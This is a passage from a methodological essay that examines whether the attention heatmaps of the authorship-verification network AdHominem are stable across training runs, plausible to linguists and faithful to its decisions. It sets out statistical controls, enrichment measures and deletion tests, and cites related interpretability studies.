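The formula also assumes that the words of a text are independent draws, and they aren't. Repetitions of a word tend to get similar weights, and so do neighbouring words, because their hidden states overlap. Suppose the 282 words behave like 94 groups of three, with nearly equal weights inside each group. There are then only 94 independent items, and the threshold rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. The published p-values are too small to the extent that the words' weights are correlated in this way.

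Every text passed the test, which does rule out unrelated rankings across the runs, because about 99 in every 100 texts would otherwise have failed. But unrelated rankings were never likely, because the five networks shared an architecture, ready-made word embeddings and most of their training data.

### Agreement about sentences rather than words

Words in short sentences tend to have higher overall weights in every run, which can hide even complete disagreement between runs about how the words rank within each sentence. For example, a review might consist of "Loved it" and "Shipping took two weeks", each with a sentence weight of 0.5, and two runs might differ on the rank of every word within its sentence.

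| Word | Overall weight, run A | Overall weight, run B |
|---|---|---|
| Loved | .30 | .20 |
| it | .20 | .30 |
| Shipping | .17 | .08 |
| took | .14 | .11 |
| two | .11 | .14 |
| weeks | .08 | .17 |

Six words make 15 pairs. Eight pairs take one word from each sentence, and all eight are concordant because every word of the short sentence outweighs every word of the long one in both runs. The other seven pairs lie within a sentence and are all discordant. Kendall's tau is therefore (8 − 7) / 15, or 0.07, which is positive even though run B completely reversed the order within both sentences. If run B had put the words of each sentence in random order, the seven within-sentence pairs would cancel out on average, and the expected tau would be 8/15, or 0.53, which would look respectable in a report on stability.

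The same arithmetic applies to any text. Let $K$ be Kendall's tau over the whole text, $K_b$ its value for the pairs between sentences, $K_w$ its value for the pairs within sentences, and $p_b$ and $p_w$ the shares of all pairs that fall into each group. Then

$$K = p_b K_b + p_w K_w$$

In a review of ten sentences with 28 words each, about 90% of word pairs span two sentences ($p_b = 0.90$) and 10% fall within one ($p_w = 0.10$). If the runs agreed perfectly on the pairs between sentences but showed no correlation in how they ordered words within a sentence, Kendall's tau would be 0.90. Real weights overlap from sentence to sentence, so $K_b$, the agreement on pairs between sentences, will be well below 1, but it still largely determines tau. A correlation over a long review therefore mostly measures whether the runs prefer the same sentences.

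Sentence length is one reason for such a preference, and position may be another. Boenninghoff and colleagues noticed that AdHominem frequently marks the last sentence of a review. Suppose two runs on a 280-word review both give each of the 28 words in the last sentence more weight than any of the other 252, and their rankings are otherwise random. Then 7,056 of the 39,060 word pairs are certain to be concordant, and the expected Kendall's tau is 0.18, well above the threshold for significance in a text of that length. The preference may be useful to the network if reviewers tend to end their reviews in characteristic ways, but it doesn't show that the runs agree about any particular word.

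The effect of sentence length depends on how the network handles padding. A network that masks padding leaves the blank positions out of the softmax, so only the real words share the sentence's weight. Without masking, the blanks get some of that weight too. If "Loved it" gets two blanks and all positions have the same score, each word in both sentences ends up with 0.125 of the review's weight, and the short sentence's advantage disappears. The advantage returns if the network learns to give blanks very low scores, because they then get almost no weight.

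Boenninghoff and colleagues mention zero-padding for short sentences but not masking. Their formula for the word weights sums over the same number of positions in every sentence, which would fit a network without masking, though published formulas often omit such details. Their released code would show whether the network uses masking, so anyone who repeats the correlation analysis should check it first.

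Computing Kendall's tau within each sentence avoids the problem. The values for single sentences are noisy (a two-word sentence can only score 1 or −1), so it makes sense to pool the within-sentence pairs from the whole review before dividing by their number. A related correction takes the overall value, subtracts the score expected from sentence effects alone, and divides by 1 minus that expected score. In the example with two sentences, an overall Kendall's tau of 0.80 becomes (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.57, which equals the agreement within sentences. The two methods give the same answer only when all pairs between sentences are concordant, so in real reviews it is better to compute the correlation within sentences directly.

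### Rankings to compare the runs with

Other possible causes of agreement need their own controls. Each control below produces rankings that reflect one of these causes but nothing learned about authors. If a control's rankings agree with one run's rankings as closely as another run's do, that cause is enough to explain the correlation between runs.

| Control | What it preserves | What an equally high correlation would mean |
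|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one run's weights across the text | The weights, but none of their order | The agreement is luck |
| Shuffle one run's weights within each sentence | The length and total weight of each sentence | The runs agree about sentences, not about words |
| Rank the words by position | The place of each word in the text | The runs share a preference for certain places |
| Rank the words by rarity | How often each word occurs in the corpus | A frequency list would give much the same heatmap |
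| Correlate untrained networks with each other | The architecture and the word embeddings | Training did not create the agreement |

The rarity control deserves particular attention in authorship verification, because rare words include most misspellings and most topic words. Kendall's partial rank correlation estimates how much agreement remains after allowing for rarity. If $K_{AB}$ is Kendall's tau between two runs, and $K_{AF}$ and $K_{BF}$ are their correlations with the ranking by rarity,

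$$K_{AB \cdot F} = \frac{K_{AB} - K_{AF}K_{BF}}{\sqrt{(1-K_{AF}^2)(1-K_{BF}^2)}}$$

If two runs correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with word rarity, their partial correlation controlling for rarity is only 0.22. This correction is rough, since runs that share nothing except rarity needn't have a partial correlation of exactly zero. A low value would show that the network's heatmap adds little to what a frequency list could have provided. It wouldn't prove that the weights are unimportant, because rare words may be the ones that identify authors.

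Even before training, the attention weights of two networks like AdHominem may be correlated. If the starting parameters are small, all words get nearly the same score, and the softmax spreads the weight almost evenly. With masked padding, the overall weights then depend mainly on sentence length. In a review of ten sentences with clearly different lengths, Kendall's tau between two such untrained networks could be almost 0.9. Training might even lower the correlation, as the weights begin to vary between words in different ways in each network.

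Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared trained transformers with an untrained control. They used four pretrained encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, on four tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of financial headlines and identifying a person's profession from a short biography. For each encoder and task, they trained a classifier on top of the encoder twice, with different starting parameters. They made a third network by copying the first and replacing the trained layers above the encoder with random ones. They then computed attributions rather than attention weights, and compared the top 25% of words by Jaccard similarity (1 minus the Jaccard distance). Two random lists of that size would score about 14%.

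The table gives the averages over the 16 combinations.

| Attribution method | Two trained networks | Trained and untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients (gradients summed along a path from a blank input) | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP (effects of removing many combinations of words) | 65% | 29% |

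For plain gradients, the 68% similarity between the two trained networks is no evidence that they learned the same thing. It is almost five times the chance level, but the comparison with a half-random network gives 69%. Most of the agreement must therefore come from what all three networks share, especially the pretrained encoder. The KernelSHAP result is much better evidence, but its figure for the two trained networks is slightly lower, so a reader without the last column would have ranked the methods in the wrong order.

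No comparable control exists for AdHominem's attention weights. Its runs share less than those of Zafar and colleagues because each run trains its own LSTMs, but they still share the word embeddings. A thorough test would therefore use one set of untrained networks that keeps the embeddings and another that randomises them too.

In other settings, agreement between seeds does separate trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal vectors into many separate features. Features from a random language model could still get high detection scores, a common measure of feature quality, but they did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained with another seed. The paper therefore proposes stability as an additional sign of faithfulness. Researchers can only tell whether stability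 is informative by measuring how much of it a random model shows.

### How much agreement other networks show

Retraining studies give some idea of how much agreement is normal, as long as each figure is compared with its own chance level. Madhyastha and Jain found that 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. They plotted the Jaccard distances for the top 20% of words, and two random selections of that size would have a distance of about 89%. So their networks agreed much more than chance would predict, but were far from interchangeable, as Madhyastha and Jain stressed. The averages hide extreme cases, such as two convolutional networks that both classified a text correctly and with high confidence but attended to completely different words. Madhyastha and Jain repeated the attention experiment with 100 seeds instead of ten and found similar patterns.

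Other researchers had searched for adversarial attention weights, which differ greatly from the original weights but hardly change the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter used variation between seeds as a baseline for judging how much difference was unusual. In their eight-seed test, they recorded the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original weights for each text. For patients without diabetes, ordinary retraining changed the weights so much that the large divergences found by the adversarial search looked less unusual.

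Unstable weights can still be useful to the network. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the weights to be uniform, the F1 score on the diabetes task fell from 0.775 to 0.706, the largest drop across their six data sets. Learned attention therefore helped most on the task where some of the weights were least reproducible.

The result for patients without diabetes may arise because a record of diabetes usually contains words that indicate it, whereas no particular word indicates its absence. The weights must still sum to 1, so different runs may put them on different words. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, created this situation deliberately. They fine-tuned 200 transformers per data set with different seeds, kept a group whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and used only texts on which the whole group gave the same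 answer. They explained the answers with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the words.

In Loncour and colleagues' first task, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James". The networks classified all the sentences correctly, and their explanations were almost identical, with nearly all the relevance on the name. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The networks still made no errors, but the agreement between their explanations fell to about 0.7 for that class.

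That agreement is surprisingly high, given that no word in these sentences marks the class and that random explanations would score about 0. Loncour and colleagues suspect that word position explains it, because average relevance was highest at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. They leave open whether the effect would disappear in longer texts.

Their 0.7 is the average correlation between each explanation and the mean of all the others. Averaging over many runs removes most of the noise, so the figure is not comparable with a correlation between two runs. If every pair of runs agrees equally well, 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two runs.

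A similar problem could arise in AdHominem whenever a reviewer writes standard English with no obvious quirks. The heatmap must still highlight something, and several runs may highlight the same thing because they all give more weight to certain positions. These reviews would be a useful test set. If Kendall's tau were as high for them as for reviews full of misspellings, it would be hard to attribute the agreement to the misspellings.

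Agreement also differed clearly between two realistic tasks studied by Loncour and colleagues. In one, their networks distinguished astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts with 99.8% accuracy. In the other, they distinguished French press articles labelled as news from those labelled as opinion with about 96% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, while the press articles require the network to relate words to each other. This explanation remains uncertain because the articles are also more than twice as long and in another language. If it is right, authorship verification is one of the harder cases, because no fixed vocabulary shows that two texts have the same author.

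*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on attention itself. Bali and colleagues trained small language models with 2 to 12 layers in 26 configurations, using 5 seeds for each 12-layer configuration and 50 for each smaller one. A transformer's attention heads have no fixed order, so head 3 in one run may correspond to head 7 in another. They therefore matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of the other run, using cosine similarity between the attention weights. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and even the shortest AdHominem review is longer than that.

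Interpreting these figures also requires knowing how similar the heads within each layer are. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in the same layer more than heads in the middle layers do. If all the heads in a layer are alike, any of them will closely match a head in another run. The early and late layers may therefore appear stable partly because their heads differ so little from one another.

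Stability also depends on how the network is trained. When Bali and colleagues replaced the usual optimiser, Adam, with AdamW, which keeps the parameters smaller, the attention heads of their deeper models became much more stable, and the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. The same network can therefore look stable or unstable depending on a setting unrelated to language.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of randomness that a seed controls. (The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many different models that are about equally accurate.) They trained 100 networks varying only the starting parameters, 100 varying only the order of the data, and 100 varying only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On tables of measurements, changing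 the starting parameters generally reduced the overlap between top attributions the most. On images, the effects of the three sources differed less. Nobody has shown that this carries over to text, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with AdHominem and would show whether its heatmaps depend mainly on the starting parameters.

Apicella and colleagues compared explanations only among networks with similar accuracy and only where two networks gave the same answer, much as Loncour and colleagues did. Without such a filter, an unstable heatmap may come from a run that trained badly. The filter on answers is harder to apply in authorship verification, because the network gives one answer for each pair of reviews rather than for each review. One solution is to choose pairs on which all runs agree and correlate the weights for each review in those pairs across runs.

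### From stable weights to important words

The correlation between runs is stronger evidence for Boenninghoff and colleagues' claim about linguistic importance the less likely that correlation would be if the weights were poor indicators.

Suppose someone thinks the weights are equally likely to be good or poor indicators. They put the probability of high agreement at 0.9 if the weights are good indicators and at 0.6 if they are poor ones, because shared embeddings, sentence lengths and positions could produce it anyway. Seeing high agreement should then raise their confidence that the weights are good indicators from 50% to only 60%. If controls had made those other causes unlikely, reducing the second probability to 0.1, the same value of Kendall's tau should raise their confidence to 90%.

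The controls cannot rule out every other explanation for the agreement. All five runs might give a high weight to "microwave" because each learned to match reviews by topic. Untrained networks would not do this, and the runs would still agree within sentences, so the word would pass every check so far. It might even affect the decision, but it would still not be evidence of authorship.

Training the runs on different topics would make this explanation easier to test. AdHominem's corpus has 24 product categories, so one run could be trained on reviews of books and films and another on reviews of kitchen and garden equipment. Both would then rank the words of the same new reviews. If the rankings still agreed, that would be much better evidence of attention to style, because the two runs would have had little opportunity to learn the same topic words.

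Low agreement between runs counts against general claims about language. If only two of AdHominem's five runs gave more weight to misspellings than to punctuation, the result would describe those two networks, not English reviews. It would not refute an explanation of one network's decision, because each run's weights could still accurately reflect how that run's network made its decisions.

Instability also does not show that the highlighted words are unimportant. Zafar and colleagues point out that texts are often redundant, with several words supporting the same answer. In one of their examples, two networks that differed only in their starting parameters both judged a favourable sentence about a thriller to be positive, but their lists of the top six tokens shared only "at" and "yarn". In the AdHominem review with "cuz", "soooo" and "w/", any of the three might be enough to suggest the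 author's style. If one run relied on "cuz" and another on "soooo", the rankings would disagree even though both words were important for identifying the author.

Networks with different attention weights may also work in much the same way. Apicella and colleagues warn that low agreement between attributions does not prove that the causal mechanisms differ. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, was much more stable than the attention heads that feed into it. This suggests that different sets of heads can lead to similar results.

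However, when Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, the less stable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions, especially in the deeper layers. The correlations were small and noisy, but they run counter to the assumption that whatever is important will reappear in every run.

For claims about language in general, averaging over many runs is safer than relying on one reference run, because a pattern in the average is less likely to be an accident of one seed. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), an earlier study of French journalism, lists the tokens with the highest average attention in the explanations from its fine-tuned models. For news articles, these include days of the week and reporting verbs such as "explained" and "indicates", which are believable signs of news writing. AdHominem's list of frequent top-five tokens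 would be more convincing if it were also averaged over runs and showed the spread between runs for each token.

An average heatmap would be less suitable for a court case, because it might not match the heatmap of any network that contributed to it. If one network attributed two letters to the same person, the explanation has to come from that network. If the other networks give the same result but highlight different words, an expert can report the result with some confidence, but should not tell the court that those particular words identify the author.

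## Comparing the highlighted words with linguists' categories

Several runs of a network can highlight the same words even if no linguist would use those words to identify an author, so the highlights' plausibility to a specialist needs a separate test. Boenninghoff and colleagues approached this by reading AdHominem's heatmaps and naming the linguistic features they saw in the dark passages. They found a wide range of features but did not count how often the same ones occur in the pale passages.

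### The reading of 100 comparisons

Boenninghoff and colleagues picked 100 text comparisons at random and coloured the texts by overall attention weight. They didn't rule out any linguistic category beforehand but concentrated on the parts with high weights. They published 29 kinds of feature, each with an example from a review. The table shows some of them.

| Group | Highlighted examples |
|---|---|
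| Spelling | "deffinatly", "clasics", "amazone", "ripoff" |
| Punctuation and special characters | "...", "&", the missing space in "book.5 Stars" |
| Capitalisation | "i" for "I", "TOTALLY AWESOME" |
| Abbreviations | "OMG", "def", "Mr" without a full stop |
| Slang and unusual words | "frikkin", "thingamajig", "cartoonish" |
| Regional and foreign words | "favourite", "cloisonne" |
| Syntax | "Will definitely read more of her books", with no subject |
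| Names | "Mrs Kuklinski" |

Forensic linguists look for many of the same features, so the list is plausible at first sight. Only one of the 29 kinds, the missing subject, is syntactic. Boenninghoff and colleagues explain that when the network marks a whole sentence, it isn't possible to identify automatically which feature was responsible. A heatmap of single words is therefore much better at showing misspellings than sentence structure.

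They also tallied the tokens that rank among the five highest-weighted in each review. Ordinary words top the list, which did not surprise them because people misspell words in individual ways. The various misspellings of "definitely" together make up 0.13% of the tally. The tally also shows that the network tends to give higher weights to nouns, adjectives and verbs related to the topic. This less flattering finding has a broader basis than the 29 examples because the tally covers every document. The heatmaps show that the network also tends to give higher weights to a review's last sentence.

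Boenninghoff and colleagues report that they were "not able to conduct a comprehensive quantitative analysis of explainability" because only experts can identify such features, and only by hand.

### Why a list of examples is weak evidence

The figure of 0.13% is hard to interpret without knowing how common the misspellings are. Each review contributes five tokens to the tally, so 0.13% amounts to one misspelled "definitely" in about 154 reviews. If one review in 150 contains such a misspelling, nearly all of the misspellings are in the network's top five, but if one review in 15 contains one, only about a tenth of them are. Even a tenth would beat chance, since five tokens are 2% of an average review, but most of the misspellings would still fall outside the top five, although a linguist would notice them at once.

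Some of the 29 kinds, such as proper nouns, "similar expressions" and combinations of nouns and digits, are also so broad that a reader could fit many highlighted words into one of them. The proper noun "Mrs Kuklinski" is the name of a character in the film under review, so it reveals the topic rather than the author's style.

The readers knew which words were highlighted when they looked for features, and people are good at finding reasons after the fact. A linguist can probably think of a reason for a highlighted comma, for example. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes had been secretly manipulated.

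Explanations can also make judges agree with each other. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024), annotators tried to pick out the candidate document by the same author as a given document, with and without a system's explanations. Their agreement score was 0.03 without the explanations and 0.45 with them, although some explanations had no effect or misled them. Two linguists who have looked at the same heatmap may therefore agree because of the heatmap.

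A convincing feature may come from the data rather than the author. *CAVE* (2024) describes a system that writes explanations for authorship verification. The system treated double quotation marks used as apostrophes ("it"s") as a sign of shared authorship, although all the documents in that fan-fiction collection had them. Annotators recognised the problem because they had read many of the texts. The missing space in "book.5 Stars" could have a similar origin, for example if compiling the data removed a line break that the reviewer had typed.

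### A blind test

A better test would have linguists label the texts before anyone looks at the weights.

1. *Define the categories* in writing, with examples of what counts and what does not.
2. *Choose the reviews without regard to attention*, from authors whom no run saw in training.
3. *Label plain text.* At least two linguists work separately through every token, without colours and without knowing the network's answer.
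4. *Measure their agreement.* Krippendorff's alpha is a common choice because it corrects for chance: 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Categories with low agreement need a better definition or have to go.
5. *Compare the labels with the weights*, separately for each run.

A hundred comparisons of average reviews contain about 56,000 tokens. That is a lot of reading, but most tokens would need no label.

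The comparison in step 5 can use a simple ratio, the *enrichment* of a category:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{category's share of attention}}{\text{category's share of tokens}}$$

An enrichment of 1 means that the category gets as much attention as it would if every token had the same weight. Both shares should be computed for each review and then averaged, because otherwise long reviews would count for more in one share than in the other.

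The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Category | Share of tokens | Share of attention | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-standard spellings | 1.5% | 6% | 4.0 |
| Topic nouns | 15% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Punctuation | 12% | 18% | 1.5 |
| Function words ("the", "of") | 40% | 16% | 0.4 |
| Everything else | 31.5% | 30% | 0.95 |

This network would favour non-standard spellings most, but topic nouns would get five times as much attention in total. It would be true both that the network picks up misspellings and that it mostly attends to topic.

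The example also shows that a list of finds proves little. A text of 50,000 tokens would contain 750 non-standard spellings. If the network had assigned its weights at random, the tenth of the text with the darkest highlighting would still contain about 75 of them, which is more than enough examples for an article.

A category can have a high enrichment because its tokens are concentrated in sentences that get more attention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a review of 100 tokens has ten punctuation marks, four of them in a final sentence of ten tokens. The final sentence gets 40% of the attention, and the network spreads each sentence's weight evenly over its tokens. If the other six marks are spread evenly over the remaining 90 tokens, punctuation gets 0.4 × 4/10 + 0.6 × 6/90, or 20% of the attention. Its enrichment is 2.0, although a full stop gets the same weight as any other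 token in its sentence. A corrected enrichment divides punctuation's share of the attention by the share it would get if each sentence kept its weight but spread it evenly. That share is also 20% here, so the corrected enrichment is 1.0.

Misspellings also need a control for rarity. Boenninghoff and colleagues removed token types with fewer than 20 occurrences from the vocabulary, which reduced it from 7,427,762 types to 317,712. Only the character stage can distinguish a misspelling outside the vocabulary from other unknown words. The right comparison is therefore with correctly spelled words that are also missing from the vocabulary, such as unusual surnames. If these had an enrichment of 3.8, rarity would explain nearly all of the misspellings' enrichment of 4.0.

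It would also help to give some linguists heatmaps with the weights shuffled among the words. If they found a linguistic category for 80% of the dark words in the shuffled heatmaps and 85% in the real ones, the original reading would be very little evidence that high weights mark linguistically important words.

### Attention to punctuation

The enrichment can be calculated from published figures only for punctuation, and those figures come from tasks other than authorship. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) trained LSTM networks with attention and added up the attention on each part of speech. Two of their tasks were to judge whether Yelp and Amazon reviews were positive or negative. Another was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing.

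| Data set | Share of attention on punctuation | Share of tokens | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 28.6% | 11.0% | 2.6 |
| Amazon | 34.0% | 10.5% | 3.2 |
| Quora | 23.0% | 11.6% | 2.0 |

Mohankumar and colleagues took this as a failure of plausibility, because they regard punctuation marks as "linguistically insignificant" for these tasks. When they retrained with a modified LSTM, the shares fell to 3.1%, 13.8% and 3.4%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each data set.

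In authorship verification, highlighted punctuation would look like a success. *A Step Towards Interpretable Authorship Verification* (2020) uses sequences of punctuation marks as features because they do not depend on content, and because habits such as "?!?" can be typical of a writer. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) cites an experiment with 40 candidate authors in which adding punctuation to a profile of word frequencies raised accuracy from 45% to 61%. In another study it covers, punctuation sequences generalised across topics better than the other kinds of character sequence. The survey also warns that punctuation may reflect an editor's habits as well as the author's, though that should matter less for Amazon reviews than for published books.

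Boenninghoff and colleagues also saw frequent highlights on hyphens, brackets, colons and commas, and listed them among the linguistic features the network found. Both teams used LSTMs on Amazon reviews and saw similar highlights, but they drew opposite conclusions because one task was about opinion and the other about style.

Punctuation is a good clue to authorship, but AdHominem may not use it as one. The sentiment networks gave punctuation up to three times its share without any need to recognise authors. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the hidden states are the cause, because each may summarise the whole context rather than its own word. A high weight on a full stop could then reflect the sentence before it. One could test whether AdHominem uses punctuation as a clue by training its encoder to predict star ratings from the same reviews. If punctuation had an enrichment of 3 in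 both networks, its high weights would probably have little to do with authorship. An enrichment of 3 for authorship and 1 for ratings would be much better evidence that AdHominem uses punctuation to recognise authors.

### Human highlights as a standard

Many studies avoid the problem of reading heatmaps by asking people to mark the important words in advance. These marks, called rationales, provide a fixed standard, but it depends on what the annotators were looking for.

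*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, posted in 2025 but with references ending in 2020) examined a task close to text comparison, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The network passed both sentences through the same LSTM encoder and used each sentence's summary to set the attention weights in the other. People had highlighted 18% of the words, and nearly three quarters of those were nouns, verbs and adjectives. The network put most of its attention on determiners, punctuation and similar tokens. A simple formula that scored each word by its similarity to the words of the other sentence matched the human highlights better than attention did.

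The annotators in that data set had instructions to ignore identical words that appeared in both sentences. Someone comparing two texts for authorship would want some of those words marked, because an odd spelling that occurs in both is useful evidence. A network that highlighted shared oddities would therefore score badly against these rationales, even though it would agree well with a forensic linguist's.

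More recent studies of transformers also find only loose agreement. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compared attention from the last layer of BERT with human rationales (the words people had marked) for three tasks. It measured agreement with F1 scores, which combine the share of highlighted words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the network highlighted.

| Task | Attention | Random highlights | Agreement between annotators (alpha) |
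|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.327 | 0.258 | 0.84 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.353 | 0.387 | 0.64 |
| Hate speech | 0.362 | 0.293 | 0.46 |

Attention did slightly better than random highlights on two tasks. It did no better on grammatical errors, where the margin of error was about 0.05. The last column shows how much the annotators who set the standard agreed with each other. They largely agreed on which words express an opinion, but much less on which words make a post hateful. The two highest agreement values may be too high because, according to Mihaila's appendix, the annotators for those tasks checked rationales written by a language model. Nobody has published a comparable agreement value for the features in AdHominem's heatmaps.

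Networks can also be trained to produce plausible highlights. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) added a penalty during training whenever one of BERT's attention heads departed from the human rationales. The F1 score for single words rose from 0.497 with ordinary BERT attention to 0.651. On a stricter measure, which counts a highlighted passage only if it overlaps a human one by more than half, the score rose from 0.130 to 0.539.

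The faithfulness tests did not show a similar gain. Removing the highlighted words lowered the network's confidence by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 for ordinary BERT, although the highlighted words alone supported the prediction better than before. When a network is trained on human highlights, its agreement with them mainly shows that the training worked.

How closely attention matches human judgments also depends on the training texts. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) compared attention with clinicians' rationales on 2,446 reports, using networks that identified the primary site of a cancer. Attention overlapped least with the rationales in networks trained on the rationales alone, and most in networks trained on both reports and rationales.

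### Asking people which heatmap is better

Collecting ratings takes less work than collecting rationales because people judge finished heatmaps. Mohankumar and colleagues took 200 examples from each of four data sets and showed annotators the text, the prediction and two heatmaps, one from the ordinary LSTM and one from the modified version. Fifteen computer science graduates took part. Three judged each example, and the majority decided. Overall, they preferred the modified network's heatmap for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews, 62.2% of the sentence pairs in an inference task, 88.4% of the Quora pairs and 99.0% of a set of simple reading-comprehension questions.

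These results show that people like the annotators find one heatmap more convincing than the other for these tasks. They can't show that the preferred one is good, since both may be poor. They can't show that it is faithful either, because the annotators knew the network's prediction but not what drove it. The annotators' preferences also may not apply to authorship tasks, where a linguist might prefer a heatmap that highlights more punctuation.

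Heatmaps can get low ratings when people judge them on their own. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research abstracts by type of study, with help from a transformer that was usually right. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings of the highlighted words ranged from 1.57 to 2.58 across the reported combinations of article type and display. The transformer's predicted probability scored above 4.

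The ratings also varied with how the weights were displayed. For systematic reviews, coloured backgrounds had an average rating of 2.58, while bars under the words averaged 1.75. AdHominem's heatmaps use coloured backgrounds, so part of their appeal may come from the visual design.

A more demanding test is whether a heatmap helps people predict what the network will do. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 students into nine groups. One group saw only a network's predictions, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation. The students then judged which new examples the network would get right. Five of the explanations were heatmaps, and none led to significantly better judgements than no explanation. Explanations based on concepts, or on what would have changed the answer, did help. On a scale from 0 to 9, students rated the usefulness of the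 heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

The study's title is stronger than its experiment can support. The network classified photographs of birds, and the heatmaps came from attribution methods such as LIME rather than from attention weights on words. Akula and Zhu also give no figures for the trust measurements, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the experiment could have detected.

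*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) reports how well people predicted whether a network would answer questions about images correctly. Their predictions were right 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% of the time with them. People tended to expect a right answer whenever the map highlighted a relevant part of the image, even though the network could attend to that part and still be wrong.

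People could easily make the same mistake with AdHominem. A heatmap with "cuz" and "soooo" in dark red looks like good forensic work, whether or not the network's answer is correct. To test the effect of heatmaps, researchers could show linguists equal numbers of correct and incorrect decisions, giving half of the linguists heatmaps and the rest plain text, and ask them which decisions to trust. If the heatmaps made the linguists more confident but no more accurate, using heatmaps in court would do harm.

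## Testing whether highly weighted words change the decision

A linguist may accept every highlighted word in a heatmap even if the network would have reached the same decision without them. Boenninghoff and colleagues tested whether such words affect the decision by replacing non-standard forms with standard ones in two pairs of reviews. The first replacement had almost no effect on the distance, and the second reversed the decision.

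### AdHominem's two substitutions

In each pair, one person had written both reviews, and AdHominem correctly put their distance below the cut at 2.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | "cuz" and "w/" | "&" |
| Replacement | "because" and "with" | "and" |
| Distance before | 1.66 | 1.60 |
| Distance after | 1.68 | 2.30 |
| Change as a share of the gap to the cut | 6% | 175% |
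| Decision afterwards | Same author (correct) | Different authors (wrong) |

The replacements got less attention than the original forms in both pairs. In the first pair, the weight of the whole sentence also fell. Boenninghoff and colleagues treat the lower attention as support for their claim that the weights pick up relevant linguistic features. The lower attention shows that the weights respond to non-standard forms. But attention fell both when the distance changed by 0.02 and when it changed by 0.70, so a fall in attention does not indicate that a word influenced the decision.

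The partner text may explain the difference. "Cuz" and "w/" occur in only one of the two reviews in the first pair. In the second pair, a complaint about a microwave contains one "&" and its partner, a review of a leg brace, contains three. The ampersand was therefore a shared habit, which AdHominem's attention weights cannot reflect. Boenninghoff and colleagues argue instead that the network relies heavily on a single feature when a text is short. They report lengths of 59 and 63 tokens for the second pair, against 120 and 130 for the first. Comparing the microwave review with an equally short review that has no ampersands would help separate the two explanations.

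The ampersand example shows that a single highly weighted token can decide a comparison, while the "cuz" example shows that changing highly weighted words can also make almost no difference. Neither example shows how often either result occurs, and Boenninghoff and colleagues do not report how they chose the words or whether they tried others. They also replaced no words with low weights. In a review as short as the one about the microwave, changing "friends" to "guests" might change the distance just as much. The first substitution also changed two words at once, so one change may have increased the distance while the other reduced it.

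### Three tests for a network that outputs a distance

More systematic tests measure the influence of every word and compare it with the attention weights. Researchers developed these tests for classifiers, which output a probability for each class. AdHominem outputs a distance instead, so the relevant measurements are how much the distance changes and whether it crosses 2.

*Gradients* show how fast the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly. Let $e_j$ be the vector that enters the LSTM for word $j$ of the first text, which in AdHominem combines the word embedding with the spelling vector. The equivalent of the score that Jain and Wallace used for classifiers is

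$$g_j = \left| e_j \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial e_j} \right|, \qquad \text{where} \qquad \frac{\partial d}{\partial e_j} = \left(\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial e_j}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{y_1 - y_2}{d}$$

The last fraction is the direction from the second feature vector to the first. A word gets a high score only if changing it would move $y_1$ towards or away from $y_2$. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, so their scores measure how the output responds to a word while its attention weight stays at the value shown in the heatmap.

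*Leave-one-out* deletes a word, passes the shortened text through the network again and records the change:

$$\Delta_j = d(\text{text 1 without word } j,\ \text{text 2}) - d(\text{text 1},\ \text{text 2})$$

A positive $\Delta_j$ means the word counted in favour of a match. Testing a 282-word review takes 282 extra passes through the encoder, but the partner's feature vector stays the same.

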